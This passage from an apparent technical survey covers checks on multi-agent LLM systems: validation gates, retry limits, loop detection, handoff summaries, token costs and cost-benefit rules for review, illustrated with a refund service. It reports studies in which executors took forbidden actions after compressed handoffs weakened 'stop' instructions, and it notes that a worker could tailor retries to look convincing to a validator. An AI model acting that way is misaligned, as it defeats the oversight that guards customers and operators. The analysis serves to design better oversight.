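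Merges per day didn't increase (48.4 before and 45.3 after), as expected, since the queue wasn't what limited merges on most days. The drawback is that if a faulty change is merged as part of a pair, engineers may be unable to undo it without disturbing the other change. Like the reviewers in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, Mergify's queue becomes less strict under pressure, but its developers chose in advance how much less strict it could become.

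### Dividing the queue by area

Changes that can't interfere with each other don't need to share a queue. SubmitQueue analyses which parts of the program each change affects and tests unrelated changes independently. Cursor's planners similarly divide the project so that workers rarely touch the same code.

Reviewing each area separately removes the check on how areas affect each other. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage queues of code changes, is about this problem. A system that examines changes one at a time can pass every public test and still accept a combination that fails hidden safety tests. It can also reject changes that work only together.

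For the refund service, it makes sense to divide the checks by customer. A checker that handles all of a customer's refunds can keep that customer's running total without consulting the other checkers. Dividing by order would speed up the queue just as much, but it would bring back the problem of the three $150 refunds that no one added up. A daily limit on refunds across all customers would still need a shared ledger.

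### Checking after the work has moved on

Deferred checking lets work continue and examines it later, as Cursor did with small errors. This removes the wait but doesn't reduce the workload, so a single validator that still had to examine all 10 results a minute separately would fall behind just as before. The later check has to require less work, for example by covering one snapshot or a sample.

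Meanwhile, other agents build on unchecked work. With 10 results a minute and a check every hour, up to 600 unchecked results can accumulate, and a mistake in an early one may have spread to many others. OpenAI's team found that Codex copied poor patterns already in the code. Its engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up, which moved the delay from before the merge to the end of the week. The delay became small only after they wrote their standards down as rules and had agents regularly look for violations and propose repairs. Lopopolo reports that a person can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

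Deferring a check is suitable only for mistakes that someone can undo. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents' behaviour, points out that checking a finished run can help with auditing and learning but can't prevent harm during the run. The refund service could check its internal case notes once a day, but it needs to check each payment before the money leaves, even if the customer has to wait.

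## Rejections, retries and loops

When a checker rejects a result, the system usually returns the work to the agent that produced it. The second attempt may fix the mistake, repeat it, introduce a new one, or pass the check by luck.

### What the worker does with a rejection

In the earlier example, if the validator tells the lookup worker only that the price is unclear, the worker may return $180 again. If the validator instead returns "the complaint is about the headphones, so give the price of that item", the worker can query the order again and find the $80.

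*Opera* (2026) describes a critic for coding agents that either lets the agent continue or picks one issue supported by the evidence and gives the smallest correction that would fix it. The issue stays open until the work meets a criterion that stays the same between rounds.

Agents don't always act on feedback. *Seq@K* (2026) examined 842 revisions and found that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some and 22% addressed none. Many of the revisions that addressed everything still failed, because the agent had broken something that passed before. A validator should therefore recheck the criteria that an earlier version met, and it helps to tell the worker what they were.

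Some agents resubmit the same work instead of revising it. In *Seq@K*'s coding tests, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's retries were identical to the previous attempt, as were 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted unchanged work. A short program can catch these copies before they take up validation time.

### Useful cycles, stuck loops and conflicting checkers

*Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) gives two examples of useful revision cycles among agents that write engineering software. In the first, a program failed because it called a function that its library didn't contain. The reviewer worked this out from the error message, the coder removed the line, and the program ran. In the second, the reviewer's suggested correction caused a new error, which the next run exposed, and the coder eventually produced a working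 version. The agents could recover from the bad suggestion because they ran the program in every round and got new evidence each time.

An agent stuck in a loop gets no new evidence. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh et al., 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that is repeated with the same arguments and returns the same result. One agent in the paper had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it never marked the server as visited.

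Two checkers with conflicting demands can also keep a worker revising indefinitely. Suppose one validator rejects any reply to a customer that doesn't identify the card receiving the refund, and another rejects any reply that contains card digits. The worker adds the digits, removes them and adds them again. Each revision fixes the problem raised in the latest rejection, so better feedback or a better worker won't end the loop. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority, or find wording that satisfies both, such as "the card you paid with".

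*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) offers two measures that can reveal this back-and-forth in code. The first is the number of elements that an agent deletes and later reintroduces, as the worker did with the card digits. The second is the share of each round's edits that fall on parts the agent has already changed. The second is weaker evidence, since an agent steadily improving one difficult function would also score high.

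Settling the conflict before anyone rewrites the work saves effort. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a reviewer and a critic agree on a single review before the main agent edits. The work goes forward only if the reviewer finds no flaws on the first pass and the critic agrees immediately. If each of them independently cleared faultless work 70% of the time, it would pass in 49% of rounds and need about two rounds on average. A reviewer that always found something to criticise would never let the work through, so this design still needs a limit on rounds.

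### How many attempts to allow

If each attempt passes with probability $q$ and the system allows at most $m$ attempts, the share of tasks left unresolved and the average number of attempts are

$$U = (1-q)^m, \qquad A = \frac{1-(1-q)^m}{q}$$

If each attempt has a 60% chance of passing and a task gets at most three attempts, 6.4% of tasks remain unresolved and the average task takes 1.56 attempts. A fourth attempt would reduce the unresolved share to 2.6%.

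These formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of passing, but real tasks differ in difficulty. If half the tasks pass 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time, the average is still 60%, but 21% of tasks remain unresolved after three attempts. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, found this kind of variation when they tested GPT-6 Astra on long calculations, where its error rate differed too much from step to step for a single rate to describe the data. Useful feedback has the opposite effect, making a second attempt more likely to pass than the first. A developer should therefore record the pass rate for the first, second and third attempts separately, and stop retrying when another attempt rarely helps.

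False rejections also add up when work has to pass several gates. If each of five gates wrongly stops 3% of good runs, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop

$$1 - 0.97^5 \approx 14\%$$

If all five gates stopped the same runs, the loss would be only 3%. One retry at each gate would reduce the 14% loss to about 0.4% if the gate evaluated the work afresh. A gate that uses a language model might do that, but a gate with fixed rules returns the same result for the same call. To pass a fixed-rule gate on a retry, the worker would have to change an action that was already correct.

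### Why retries weaken a gate

Retries also give bad work more chances to pass. If a validator wrongly accepts 5% of bad work, and a worker submits bad work three times, the chance that the validator accepts one of the attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

The 14% figure assumes that the worker never gets the task right and that the validator's errors on the three attempts are independent. If the validator consistently misses one kind of error, an answer with that error passes on the first attempt and retries make no difference. If the worker uses each rejection to make its answer look more convincing, the figure could be higher.

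Many validators are much more lenient than this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems. At that rate, 71% of persistently wrong work would pass within three attempts. Other validators are too strict. One accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

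Most workers sometimes succeed. Let $e$ be the chance that an attempt is wrong, $a$ the chance that the validator accepts wrong work, and $r$ the chance that it rejects correct work. Zhao and colleagues prove that, if attempts are independent and these rates stay the same, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

$$\frac{e\,a}{e\,a + (1-e)(1-r)}$$

For a worker that is wrong 40% of the time, and a validator that accepts 5% of wrong work and rejects 3% of correct work, the results are:

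| Outcome | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct work accepted | 58.2% | 90.6% |
| Wrong work accepted | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Unresolved | 39.8% | 6.3% |

Retries let more wrong work through, but when all tasks are equally hard, it remains 3.3% of everything the validator accepts. When some tasks are harder than others, that share rises, because the easy tasks pass early while the hard ones are retried repeatedly, and each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

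Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect in programming. They had models generate programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a more thorough set. Once they accounted for the harm from wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free. For a weak model, the best number could be zero if a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good. Those models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but retries still concentrate on the tasks that are hardest for a model. The refund service could therefore send a member of staff any refund that passes only on the third attempt.

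### How much work to repeat

The cost of a rejection also depends on how much work the agent has to redo. If a check comes only at the end of a long chain of steps, one error can send the agent back to the start. Checking after every step avoids this but costs more. Zhao and colleagues calculate the best interval for a checker that makes no mistakes. When errors are rare and checks are cheap relative to the work between errors, it is approximately

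$$k^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{c}{\varepsilon}}$$

where $c$ is the cost of a check, measured in steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an error at each step.

In the test, GPT-6 Astra made an error at about 4.9% of steps, and a check counted as 0.874 of a step. With these values, the formula gives a checking interval of about four steps. On 100 new 16-step calculations, checking every four steps failed once and used the equivalent of 25 model calls on average, the fewest of any policy that met the target of at least 90% success. The check was an ordinary program that could verify the arithmetic exactly, which few real tasks allow. The method also requires steps that the agent can undo, so the refund service would have to put its last checkpoint before the payment.

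### Faults that survive a retry

A retry works best when the original problem was temporary. *OrchestraBench* tested this by introducing five kinds of fault into chains of calculations in which each step needed the previous answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 30 runs with each fault. It recovered from every tool failure by doing the calculation itself, and from 30% of ambiguous instructions. It never recovered when its context contained wrong information, earlier outputs conflicted or it had to act too early. With these three faults, retries repeated the error and only delayed its detection.

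The three faults also spread to every later step, so they did more damage in longer chains. When the researchers presented the same calculations as a loan application, recovery fell to 70% for tool failures and rose to 40% for ambiguous instructions, but stayed at zero for the other three faults. Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 showed much the same pattern in the original version.

In a further test, the model recovered from 67% of the harder faults when it received the correct value from the previous step, and from 8% when it didn't. A retry therefore needs new evidence, or at least needs the bad evidence removed. In the refund service, the orchestrator would have to name the headphones, since repeating its original request would only produce $180 again.

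*OrchestraBench* used one model to simulate the whole chain, and the researchers wrote the faults into its prompts and left them there during retries. The zeros partly result from this design, so they are not estimates of how often real systems recover. But the experiment shows that a retry can't be expected to work if the agent reads the same misleading text again.

### How common repetition and endless runs are

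In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published MAST, a classification of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, with more than 1,600 labelled records of runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 34.3% of failures to three of MAST's categories: repeated steps (15.7%), failure to recognise that a task is complete (12.4%), and stopping too early (6.2%).

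Repetition was also common in successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in at least 59% of both successful and failed runs. A repeated step is therefore not enough reason by itself to stop a run, though it does warrant a closer look.

Chen and colleagues found a stronger association with failure using a narrower definition, in which the result also has to be the same. Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 48% and 12%. But difficult tasks may cause both loops and failures. When they trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average number of steps fell from 15 to fewer than 5, but the success rate hardly changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. The success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

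Developers run into these problems outside benchmarks too. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* examined 944 problem reports from 21 projects. The largest category, orchestration and execution, included 62 problems with coordination and handoffs and 40 with control flow, such as steps that ran in the wrong order or repeated unexpectedly. The paper classed endless loops and failures to stop separately. In one report, parallel agents kept repeating their tasks while the component that should have combined the results never started. The counts include only problems that developers chose to report, so they don't measure how often a typical system gets stuck.

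*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 projects for loops that could run indefinitely. It confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects (0.7%), and a quarter of the loops were retries without an effective limit. In one project, a planner kept asking a model for a plan until the software could read the answer. The code discarded the error messages, so badly formatted answers could keep the loop running and adding charges indefinitely. The true number of projects with such loops is probably higher, because the search covered only loops visible in the code's structure.

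### Limits and loop detectors

The simplest protection is a limit on attempts, enforced by ordinary code. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes an orchestrator for tax cases that gives each subtask a fixed number of retries. A failed check, a timeout or an incomplete answer uses up one retry. The orchestrator records the count in a progress ledger, and when the retries run out, it marks the case as failed and keeps the record for analysis.

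Hou and colleagues point out that a cap on an agent's turns doesn't limit an evaluator that keeps restarting the agent, because the turn count resets each time. Separate limits can multiply. If a worker tries a tool three times, a validator allows three versions of the work and the orchestrator allows three plans, the tool may run 27 times. One budget for the whole task, in attempts, tokens or money, prevents this. Tokens are often the better unit because each retry usually adds to the text the next one must process.

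A budget stops a loop only after the agent has used it up. A detector can react sooner, as some supervisor agents do when they see repeated calls. According to Chen and colleagues, the coding system OpenHands treats an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also suggests comparing the meaning of recent actions, which can catch a worker that rewords the same request. This looser test will cause more false alarms, but even the exact test can be wrong, since a payment worker checking the status of a bank transfer may correctly receive "pending" ten times.

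After detecting a loop, the system can give the agent a hint, block the repeated action, return to an earlier state or ask a person. Blocking may not stop the agent from trying to repeat itself. When Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Summaries that listed the agent's past actions didn't reliably reduce loops either. Loops occurred in 52.0–62.7% of runs with these summaries, compared with 57.3% with ordinary ones.

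*Magentic-One* (2024), an early general-purpose multi-agent system, used a stall counter instead. At each step, its orchestrator answered five questions:

- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent receive?

In *Magentic-One*, the orchestrator increased a counter when it found a loop or a lack of progress. Once the count exceeded two, the orchestrator reviewed what had gone wrong, updated its list of facts and wrote a new plan. The agents then cleared their contexts and started again, which removed both misleading text and useful details. This design tolerates a brief setback and can detect two checkers that keep reversing each other's changes, even if no action repeats exactly. But the language model that judges progress may wrongly classify activity as progress. *Magentic-One*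 therefore also allowed limits on the number of attempts and the total time.

### When the attempts run out

When *Magentic-One* reached its limit without a final answer, it returned its best guess. This makes sense in a benchmark that doesn't penalise wrong answers. In the refund service, a best guess could send the customer $180. The system should instead return what it has established, such as the delivery date and the list of items, and mark the refund amount as unresolved. If it doesn't mark the gap, the next agent may treat the partial result as complete.

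Some cases need human review. The reviewer should receive the last version of the work, the reasons for each rejection and any evidence the checkers disagreed about. A reviewer given only the final verdict would have to repeat the investigation. If two validators keep contradicting each other, the system should send the case to a reviewer as soon as it detects the pattern, since further attempts only add to the cost.

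Retrying an action takes more care than regenerating text. Suppose the payment tool sends $80 but times out before confirming the payment. The worker sees an error and tries again, and the customer receives $160. The shop's running total won't prevent this if it records a refund only after confirmation. The usual protection is to attach the same unique identifier to every attempt at one payment, so the payment service can recognise a repeat request as a duplicate. If the service doesn't support this, the system should check whether the first payment went through before letting the worker try again.

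## Context lost and re-sent between agents and checkers

Summaries passed between agents and checkers lose details that someone needs later, while full texts are expensive to send repeatedly. Both problems can occur in the same case, because a checker that receives too little usually requests more.

### How an instruction to stop becomes a passing remark

Suppose the fraud worker in the refund service reads 3,000 tokens of account records and finds that the customer has also asked their bank to reverse the $80 charge. If the shop refunds the charge too, the customer could get the money twice. The worker reports that nobody should issue a refund until the payments team confirms that the bank has closed the dispute.

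The orchestrator shortens this to "$80 refund due, bank dispute noted". The validator confirms that the amount matches the price of the headphones and asks only for the delivery date. A worker reads the records again and adds the date, and the validator approves the refund. Models have now processed the same records twice, but no agent has restored the instruction to wait, so the payment worker sends the $80.

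*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of loss in 1,296 simulated office tasks. In each task, a reviewer correctly identified an obstacle, such as a missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff for an executor, which chose an action without seeing the original policy. When the handoff stated the obstacle in full, the executor never took a forbidden action. When the model compressed the finding through several simulated steps, it weakened the obstacle in 97.2% of handoffs, and the executor took a forbidden action in 31.9%. Handoffs that left the next agent to sort out the approval weakened fewer obstacles (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%).

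These rates don't show how often ordinary summaries fail, because Sun and colleagues chose kinds of handoff likely to weaken an obstacle and told the executor that a mere caveat was no reason to stop. In a smaller comparison, a light summary weakened 25% of the obstacles but led to no forbidden actions. A developer who checked only the final actions would have missed the weakening.

### Summaries of summaries

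Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure what is lost in a chain of summaries. A single agent played eight rounds with its whole history available. This was compared with a chain of eight agents that played one round each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough space to state all the rules. With four of the six models tested, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did after four rounds. With the other two models, the eighth agent fell even further behind the single agent.

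New agents that received the complete record did about as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not cause the loss. Most of it came from writing each note from the previous note. In the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol's chain lost the most, letting the writers also read the records of all earlier rounds raised its average score from 1.65 to 3.47 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for the single agent. Over all 56 games, access to the records recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 61%. Asking the writers to list what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open made little difference.

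Liu suggests that agents drop observations because it isn't yet clear that the observations matter. Similarly, the lookup worker left out the price of the headphones because nobody had told it that the complaint was about headphones. In games that Sol could work out within two rounds, the chain lost almost nothing. Summarising a settled fact is therefore much safer than summarising an unfinished investigation.

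Information also gets lost when a supervisor agent instructs its workers. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a benchmark for models that write instructions for other agents, found that these models sometimes omit background a worker needs. Some put the instruction to read a file inside that file, so the worker can't see it until after opening the file.

### When the orchestrator rewords an answer

An orchestrator can also introduce errors by rewording a worker's answer for the customer. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, a LangChain study, Fu-Hinthorn (2025) compared three designs on 100 retail customer-service tasks using GPT-4o. Fu-Hinthorn also gave the systems tools and instructions for unrelated subjects, such as pharmacies and restaurants. The single agent's score dropped sharply with two or more of these subjects. Workers that replied directly to the customer scored slightly higher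 and used fewer tokens than those that replied through an orchestrator. Fu-Hinthorn attributes both differences mainly to the orchestrator's rewording.

LangChain then made three changes to the orchestrator design. It removed the orchestrator's routing messages from the workers' histories, gave the orchestrator a tool for forwarding an answer unchanged, and tried different names for the handoff tools. Together, the changes improved the score by nearly 50%, but Fu-Hinthorn gives no figure for forwarding alone. Forwarding suits these tasks particularly well because each needed only one worker. When a reply combines several workers' findings, an agent still has to write it. Forwarding also passes on a worker's mistakes uncorrected.

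### What it costs to send a document again

Sending everything avoids these losses, but the amount of text grows quickly. If five agents each receive an 8,000-token document in each of 20 rounds, the total is

$$5 \times 20 \times 8{,}000 = 800{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

even if nobody changes a word. If the software adds a new copy to each agent's history every round and keeps the old ones, the last prompt contains 20 copies, and the models process 8.4 million tokens in total.

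Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, proposes a way to avoid most of these deliveries. It comes from computer processors, whose cores keep local copies of shared memory and have to know when another core has changed it. For agents, it works like this:

1. A coordinator records which agents have a current copy of each document.
2. An agent that wants to edit a document asks for exclusive permission.
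3. When the agent saves its changes, the coordinator marks all the other copies as stale. Each notice takes about 12 tokens.
4. An agent with a stale copy gets the new version only when it next needs the document.

If the document changes several times before an agent reads it again, the software therefore delivers it to that agent only once. In the example above, if one agent edited the document three times and the other four read every version, the software would deliver 17 copies, or 136,000 tokens.

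Parakhin tested the method with four agents, three documents and 40 steps. The method reduced the tokens sent by 95.0% when 5% of the agents' actions were edits and by 84.2% when half were. These results come from a simulation without language models, so they don't show what a live system would save.

The comparison also favours the method because the baseline sent all three documents to all four agents at every step, although each agent acted in only 75% of the steps and used one document at a time. Sending an agent only the document it was about to use would have saved about 75% of the tokens without tracking stale copies. Tracking them would then have reduced the remaining tokens by about 80% when edits were rare and by a little over a third when edits were frequent.

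Waiting until an agent needs a document can use more tokens than updating the agents' copies after every edit. In another simulation, where agents held only references to documents and opened them on demand, waiting used 341,036 tokens and updating after every edit used 16,798. But 16,798 tokens is only about four documents of the size in the main test, so that count may leave out some of the updates.

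A more basic limitation is that the simulation counts only deliveries. An up-to-date document that stays in an agent's context needs no new delivery, but the model still processes it at every call. The method helps most when agents can leave a document outside their context until they need it.

### Why editing early text is expensive

Providers reduce the cost of repeated text through prompt caching. They store the results computed for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Parakhin puts the usual discount at 50–90%. Each token's stored result depends on all the tokens before it, so if an early word changes, the provider has to recompute everything after it.

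Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens of instructions, then an 8,000-token document and 10,000 tokens of history, and reused text is billed at a tenth of the normal rate. Correcting a price at the top of the document means reprocessing the 18,000 tokens from that point on, so the next call costs as much as 18,200 tokens at the normal rate. If a 50-token correction were added at the end instead, the call would cost as much as 2,050, but the prompt would then contain both prices, and the model might use the wrong one.

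Checkers often don't get this discount. A different model can't reuse the worker's stored computation, and the same model can't either if the checker's prompt begins with its own instructions. Putting the shared document before the instructions can avoid the second problem.

### A fresh start or the full history

Long histories can also make agents less accurate. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, track an account balance through a series of transactions, some of which referred to earlier ones only by number. Working as a single agent, the model got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was above 36,000.

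A second system started a new agent after every five transactions. Each agent left a short note with the balance, any money on hold and the last twelve transactions. After 20 transactions, the final balance was right in 64% of runs, compared with 49% for the single agent. After 100, it was right in 10% of runs, compared with none for the single agent. By then, the second system had processed about 0.2 million prompt tokens per run, compared with 2 million for the single agent.

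Under Anchan and Sen's model, if errors rise steadily with the length of the context, the best number of steps before a fresh start is approximately

$$m^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}$$

where $h$ is roughly the chance that a handoff causes a failure, $\lambda$ is the increase in the error rate per token of context, and $k$ is the number of tokens each step adds. Their measurements give about five steps. The estimate of $h$ is very uncertain and could be zero, but the formula shows why a model that handles long text better should hand over less often.

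Short notes beat the full history here but lost to it in Liu's games, and differences between the two setups may explain why. Anchan and Sen knew in advance what the next agent would need and told the writer to include it, while the agents in Liu's games were still trying to find out what mattered. Liu also tested stronger models, which probably made better use of a long record.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted programming agents at 181 points and had new agents finish the tasks. Every new agent received the partly changed files, and some also received the first agent's full record or notes about its work. The table shows the results for two of the three models that took over.

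| Received with the files | First prompt, characters | Qwen: prompt tokens | Qwen: solved | Devstral: prompt tokens | Devstral: solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 7,200 | 1.63M | 46.4% | 3.94M | 34.3% |
| Full record | 87,000 | 0.81M | 52.5% | 1.66M | 49.2% |
| Free-form notes | 9,800 | 0.60M | 51.4% | 2.30M | 43.6% |
| Notes with fixed fields | 10,000 | 0.66M | 50.8% | 2.30M | 44.8% |

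Giving the new agents the full record made the first prompt twelve times as long but cut total token use by more than half, because they didn't have to rediscover what the first agent had done. Sending as little as possible can therefore increase total token use. Qwen needed even fewer tokens with notes, while Devstral did better with the full record. Fixed fields were no better than free-form notes overall.

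### What to put in a handoff

Fixed fields are more useful for facts that the next agent must not ignore. When Sun and colleagues added four fields to damaged handoffs, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The fields gave the instruction to stop, the condition for continuing, the person or team responsible, and what to do in the meantime. In a separate comparison, adding only the instruction to stop also prevented every forbidden action, while adding only the condition for continuing left the rate at 73.4%.

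A handoff from the fraud worker could combine these fields with references to the evidence:

```
task:         refund for broken headphones, order 4471
status:       STOP, do not pay
until:        the bank has closed its dispute over the $80
responsible:  payments team
meanwhile:    tell the customer the case is under review
evidence:     order_4471 (version 3), dispute_882 (version 1)
not checked:  customer's photo of the damage
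```

The references keep the handoff short and let the next agent open the originals. The agent can use the version numbers to check whether a record has changed since the fraud worker read it. Without the last line, an agent may assume that someone has checked everything the handoff doesn't mention.

Software that cleans up evidence before passing it on can remove too much. Lin and colleagues found that agents used details that looked like noise, such as the HTML structure of a web page or a marker showing that text had been cut off. If an order page lists two items and says "2 of 5 shown", a cleaned version with only the two items looks like a complete order. Lin and colleagues blame excessive compression for small drops in accuracy on some benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test, the score fell from 81.08 to 79.80, but no experiment isolated the cause. More cautious software would keep structural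 details, cut-off markers and a link to the original.

At Cursor, workers' handoffs also include concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the plan, according to Lin. Workers can therefore report problems that nobody asked about. Cursor's agents regularly rewrite their working notes instead of adding to them, which removes outdated information. Liu's results suggest that they should rewrite the notes from the original records, since a rewrite based only on the previous version could repeat its omissions. Placing the notes near the end of the prompt preserves most of the benefit of caching.

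The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes two ways Cursor shared knowledge between agents. For knowledge that many agents need, Cursor tried giving every agent a shared guide at startup, with a fixed line limit. Agents also recorded design decisions in separate documents, and the code linked to them. An agent working on that code could read the original decision, and the compiler checked that the link still worked.

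### Letting the checker read the original

A checker that reads only the orchestrator's summary can't tell what the summary left out. In another test by Sun and colleagues, the executor received the same damaged handoffs along with the result of a permission lookup. Forbidden actions again fell from 85.2% to zero. But the handoffs were still damaged, so another agent that relied on them without the lookup could still take a forbidden action.

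In the refund service, the validator should therefore receive the customer's complaint, the proposed payment and references to the order and dispute records. It can open the item list without reading every message between the agents. When a check needs only one field, such as whether a bank dispute is open, the payment gate can query the database directly without using model tokens. It should do this immediately before paying, because the customer may have contacted the bank after the validator read the record.

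## Choosing which checks to make and where

If a company put a gate, a model-based validator and a human reviewer at every step of its system, many of these checks would cost more than the mistakes they prevented. To choose among them, a developer can start by estimating how much each check saves.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself when

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,R$$

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents per action, and the right side is its average cost. The terms are:

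- $p$, the chance that an action is a violation
- $d$, the catch rate, or the share of violations that the check stops
- $L$, the loss from a violation that gets through
- $c$, the cost of running the check once, including the cost of the delay
- $f$, the false-rejection rate, or the share of permitted actions that the check stops
- $R$, the cost of one false rejection, such as staff time or a lost customer

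Suppose 1% of actions are violations, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly stops 2% of the other actions. If each check costs $0.02 and each false rejection costs $5, the check costs about $0.12 per action, of which $0.10 comes from false rejections. It is worth making if a violation would cost more than about $13. For violations that would cost $500, it prevents an average loss of $4.50 per action, compared with only $0.045 for violations that would cost $5. Running the check for free would lower the break-even loss only to $11, while halving the false rejections would lower it to about $8.

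In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) measured these rates for a model that read the end of a finished customer-service conversation and decided whether to accept the result. On retail tasks, where the agents got about 60% of the results wrong, the model rejected 61% of wrong results and 17% of correct ones, at a cost of less than one cent per conversation. If a false rejection costs $5, the check would pay for itself whenever a wrong result costs more than about $1. If the agent failed only 1% of the time, a wrong result would have to cost more than about $143. In a small airline test, the model rejected 7 of 17 correct results, and at that rate of false rejection the $143 threshold would rise to about $340. A check that saves money with a weak agent can lose money after an upgrade, so the company should repeat the calculation whenever it changes the agent.

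The value formula that Zhang and colleagues use leaves out the loss from false rejections, because it counts correct work as a success even if the check withholds it. They also point out that a rejection at the end of a run may leave earlier refunds in place. In that case, the check prevents less than the full loss $L$.

### Stronger checks, limited budgets and holding back

If a system already has a check, a stronger one is worth only the improvement it brings. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for a chain of agents in which each agent checks the work it receives before adding to it. A stronger check pays when

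$$c_2 - c_1 \le L\,(1-g)\,\mu\,(d_2 - d_1)$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of incoming work that is already wrong, and $g$ is the chance that the agent then makes a new error. If a wrong result costs $50, 4% of incoming work is wrong, and the agent errs 1% of the time, then raising the catch rate from 70% to 90% is worth about $0.40 per item. If the agent errs half the time, the same improvement is worth only $0.20, because half the results will be wrong anyway. In the refund service, even a perfect check of the order record can't stop the payment worker from entering the wrong amount afterward.

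A company may be able to make only a fixed number of checks, for example because it has one reviewer. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, when all checks cost the same, the best policy is to start with the cases where a check most reduces the chance of error. A shop reviewing refunds would also weight each case by the money at stake. A $60 refund with a 10% chance of being wrong puts $6 at risk on average, while a $400 refund with a 1% chance puts $4 at risk, so the reviewer should check the $60 refund first.

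Sometimes the best choice is to hold an action back without checking it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which studies when an agent should rely on a stored fact, proves that an imperfect check is useful only within a range of possible losses. Whatever the verdict, the agent should act if the possible loss is below that range and hold back if it is above. In the example above, an action that passes the check still has about a 0.1% chance of being a violation. If holding it back costs $5, the company should hold back any action that could lose more than about $4,900 even if it passes, so there is no reason to check it first.

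### Where the rule fails

Companies often don't know the value of $p$ that the rule requires. If staff examine 300 past refunds and find no violations, the true rate could still be about 1%. The rate can also change once people learn what the company checks. If the shop never checks refunds below the $13 break-even point, a dishonest customer can request many $12 refunds. The shop therefore needs some control over the total amount refunded, even if checking each small refund isn't worthwhile.

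The rule also works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose each action has a one-in-100-million chance of causing a $10 million loss. The check above would prevent an average loss of $0.09 per action and cost $0.12, so by the rule the company should omit it. But nobody can measure such a small chance reliably, and if it were really one in 50 million, the company should make the check. The average also doesn't account for the possibility that the company wouldn't survive the loss.

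In such cases, limiting the possible loss is better than estimating its probability. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, includes an example from the data-privacy company Terminal 3. Before each monthly payroll run, the human resources director sets a maximum for the total bank transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority, regardless of how unlikely the company thinks an error is.

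The rule also fails when the loss falls on someone else. If an agent wrongly rejects a job application, the applicant bears most of the harm, and a company that counts only its own losses will set $L$ too low. Rights and legal duties may require a check even if it costs more than it saves.

### Block what can't be undone and review the rest later

A later review doesn't hold up any action, but its value depends on how much damage it can still repair. If it can recover a share $s$ of the loss, it saves $p\,d\,s\,L$. This share is close to 1 for a mistake in an internal case note, but may be close to zero for a refund sent to the wrong person.

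*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends planning before deployment how to recover from each type of action, and asking for more evidence and independent review when an action is harder to repair. It also recommends judging an undo by its consequences. For example, reverting a file doesn't retract a version the company has already released.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides actions into five classes and suggests a policy for each. The examples in the last column apply these classes to the refund service.

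| Class | Can someone undo it? | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing changes | Act | Look up an order |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit a case note |
| Compensable | A further step gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Book a courier with a fixed cancellation fee |
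| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Pay a refund |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall it or make up for it | Never act without authorisation | Email a customer's address to a manufacturer |

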